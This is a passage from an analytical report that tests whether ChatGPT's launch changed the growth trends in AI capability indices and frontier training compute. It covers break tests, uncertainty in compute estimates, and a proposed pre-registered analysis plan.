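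With so little data before ChatGPT's launch, the choice of trend shape can reverse the result. A Chow test on the 17 records, with the break fixed at 30 November 2022, compares a slope of 45 points a year before the launch with 13 after it. F is about 3.8 and the p-value about 0.05, so an analyst could report that progress slowed sharply when ChatGPT came out. But extending the pre-launch line to the launch date gives a score of 150, which no model achieved until GPT-5 in August 2025.

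Fitting a kink at the same date instead gives a speed-up, from about 7 points a year to 12, because the two lines have to meet. The change in slope has a p-value of about 0.3 and a 95% interval of roughly −6 to +17 points a year. The kink is the more believable shape, but the interval includes both a large slowdown and a speed-up bigger than the one in 2024.

Adding older models would not help much. When Epoch relaxed its rules to admit them, it found only two from 2019 and 2020, and left them out to avoid a gap in the series. Epoch adds that its conclusions change little without the models from before 2023, so its 2024 kink is not evidence about 2022. Newer versions of the index are no better for detecting a break in 2022, because the September 2026 trend from Epoch AI starts in 2023, as do the 59 benchmarks listed in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

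METR's time horizon series starts in 2019 but has only three models from before the launch, and the third counts only if the stand-in for GPT-3.5 is given the original's release date. A trend line fitted to those three grows 2.9x per year, compared with 4.6x on the same tasks since 2023. Three points leave only one degree of freedom, so the 95% interval for the early rate runs from 0.06x to about 140x per year, which is too wide to establish a speed-up. The enlarged task set doesn't help, because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 weren't tested on it. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), testing them would have required significant changes to the software that lets models use tools.

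### Newer data on compute

We found no published test for a break in frontier compute that uses data from after May 2024, but Epoch AI has updated its growth rates. Its November 2026 estimate for frontier language models is 5x per year since 2020, and an Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Epoch AI elsewhere defines frontier models as those among the five largest when they were released. The 2024 study found 5.0x per year for the ten largest language models after mid-2020, so the newer estimate is practically the same despite its stricter definition of the frontier.

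This agreement is weaker evidence against a break than it looks. Epoch says compute along the trend has grown about 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at 5x per year. If the series starts in January 2020, its midpoint is November 2022. When the growth rate changes at the midpoint of a series of evenly spaced models, a single straight line fitted on a log scale has a slope halfway between the earlier and later slopes. Growth of 4x per year before ChatGPT's release that month and 6.25x per year after it would therefore also give 5x overall, as would 6.25x followed by 4x.

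The series since 2018 has a similar limitation. Epoch found much the same results whether the series started in 2017, 2018 or 2019, but that comparison doesn't test whether the trend changed partway through.

A rough comparison of the largest models is more direct. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, training compute grew from 3.1 × 10²³ to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 4.5x per year. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it grew 3.9x per year. GPT-4 is a suitable dividing point because OpenAI must have planned its training before ChatGPT's launch. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's compute, and the estimate has a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This table shows what happens at each end of that interval:

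| GPT-4's training compute (FLOP) | Growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.2x per year | 5.9x per year |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.5x per year | 3.9x per year |
| 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 5.9x per year | 2.8x per year |

One uncertain estimate is enough to turn a slight slowdown into a marked speed-up or a much sharper slowdown.

The most recent data are also hard to interpret. Epoch's summary, which links to a survey from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run a year after its release. If growth had continued at 4x per year, the largest run would have reached 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Growth may have slowed, but it is at least as likely that developers have trained larger models without publishing enough information to estimate their compute.

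The newer capability data support the trend that began in 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in mid-September 2026 with a score of 166. Epoch's line for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June, had predicted 165.8.

### The case for a break

The best evidence for a ChatGPT effect comes from chip sales. According to Epoch's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5x per year since 2024. If it had grown only 2.5x in 2023, it would have ended the year at less than half its actual level. Developers needed time to install those chips and train models on them, which could help explain why capability began to grow faster in 2024.

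ChatGPT could also have mattered without changing the compute trend, by preventing a slowdown. Epoch estimates that training costs rise 3.5x per year, so a developer needs far more money each year just to stay on the old trend. Epoch tentatively attributes the 2018 slowdown to growth becoming harder once it required large dedicated clusters. Without ChatGPT, investors might have refused to pay for the next clusters, and growth might have slowed again. A break test only compares the new trend with the old one, so it cannot detect an event that prevented a slowdown.

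Finally, the tests are weak. None of the published compute results rules out a rise from 4x to 5x or 6x per year.

### The case against a break

The November 2022 jump appears only in the widest group of language models, where a model that includes the jump scores worse than a straight line. The clear breaks in compute series with long pre-2022 records occur in other years and go in the opposite direction.

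The old trend also predicts the largest later model well. Growth of 4x to 5x per year from GPT-3 in May 2020 gives between 3.6 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2025, and Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ is inside that range. If growth had risen from 4x to 8x per year at ChatGPT's launch, the largest model would have used about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than four times Grok 4's estimate. A rise to 5x would have given 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too close to Grok 4's estimate to rule out.

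This prediction would be more impressive if someone had made it in 2020. Epoch's trend for notable models up to June 2020 was 3.2x per year, and its top-10 trend was 6.9x. Extending those two rates from GPT-3 gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ and about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for July 2025, a fiftyfold difference.

The surge in chip sales doesn't necessarily mean the largest training runs grew faster. Companies also use chips to serve customers, and new competitors bought some to train smaller models. The surge was temporary, so it looks more like a jump in supply than a lasting change in how fast supply grows. Reasoning models are a more direct explanation of the 2024 bend in capability than a product launch about a year and a half earlier.

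The evidence against the claim that the largest training runs began to grow much faster in 2022 is stronger than the evidence for it, but it does not rule out a moderate speed-up. There is too little evidence to tell whether the trend in capability changed that year.

### A plan to register

An analyst could settle more of this by fixing the whole analysis before the next data arrive. This plan tests whether the growth of the largest training runs increased after ChatGPT's launch:

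| Choice | Registered decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Series | Training compute in Epoch's database, saved on 1 July 2027 | Leaves six months for late entries |
| Frontier rule | Running top 10 of all kinds of model, ranked from 2010 | The list is full long before the window starts, and language models' catching up has little effect |
| Window | 1 September 2019 to 31 December 2026 | Starts after the interval for the 2018 slowdown |
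| Break date | 31 May 2023 | Six months after the launch, and near the middle of the window, where the test is strongest |
| Test | Hinge regression on log₁₀ of compute, two-sided, at the 5% level | The claim concerns growth, not a one-off gain |
| Exclusions | Models that spent most of their compute on simulation, and compute imputed from benchmark scores | The analyst can check both without seeing the trend |
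| Change that would count | 0.18 orders of magnitude per year, as from 4x to 6x | Compute would be 7.6 times higher after five years |
| Further checks | Near-record rule, imputed values included, an assumed correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring residuals | Reported whatever they show |

The plan also needs a rule for interpreting the result. If the 95% interval for the change in slope lies entirely above zero, growth increased. If it lies entirely below 0.18, any increase was too small to count. If both are true, growth increased, but by too little to count. Any other interval is inconclusive.

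Published results suggest how likely each outcome is. Epoch's top-10 series since 2018 has an 80% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x per year, which implies a standard error of about 0.036 for the slope. The standard error of a change in slope in mid-series is about four times as large, or 0.14. If the registered series is equally precise, estimated growth would have to rise from 4x to nearly 8x for the change to be significant, and a real rise to 6x would produce a significant result only about one time in five. Detecting that rise 80% of the time would require roughly five times as many models over the same dates.

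The end date matters because growth may soon slow. Epoch estimates that training runs have been getting 1.4x longer each year and that developers will have little reason to extend them beyond about nine months. Runs would reach that length around May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5x to 3.6x per year. In a window that ran to 2030, that slowdown could cancel out an earlier speed-up.

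Analysts have already seen the charts up to 2026, so registering the 2023 date can't make it a blind choice. A test on future models avoids that problem and is the only good option for capability. Epoch's line for reasoning models predicts that a record set on 1 January 2027 will score 170, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. An analyst could register now that three successive records above the intervals for their dates would count as a new speed-up. The scores would have to come from the version of the index used for that forecast, because Epoch AI changed its method in November 2026.
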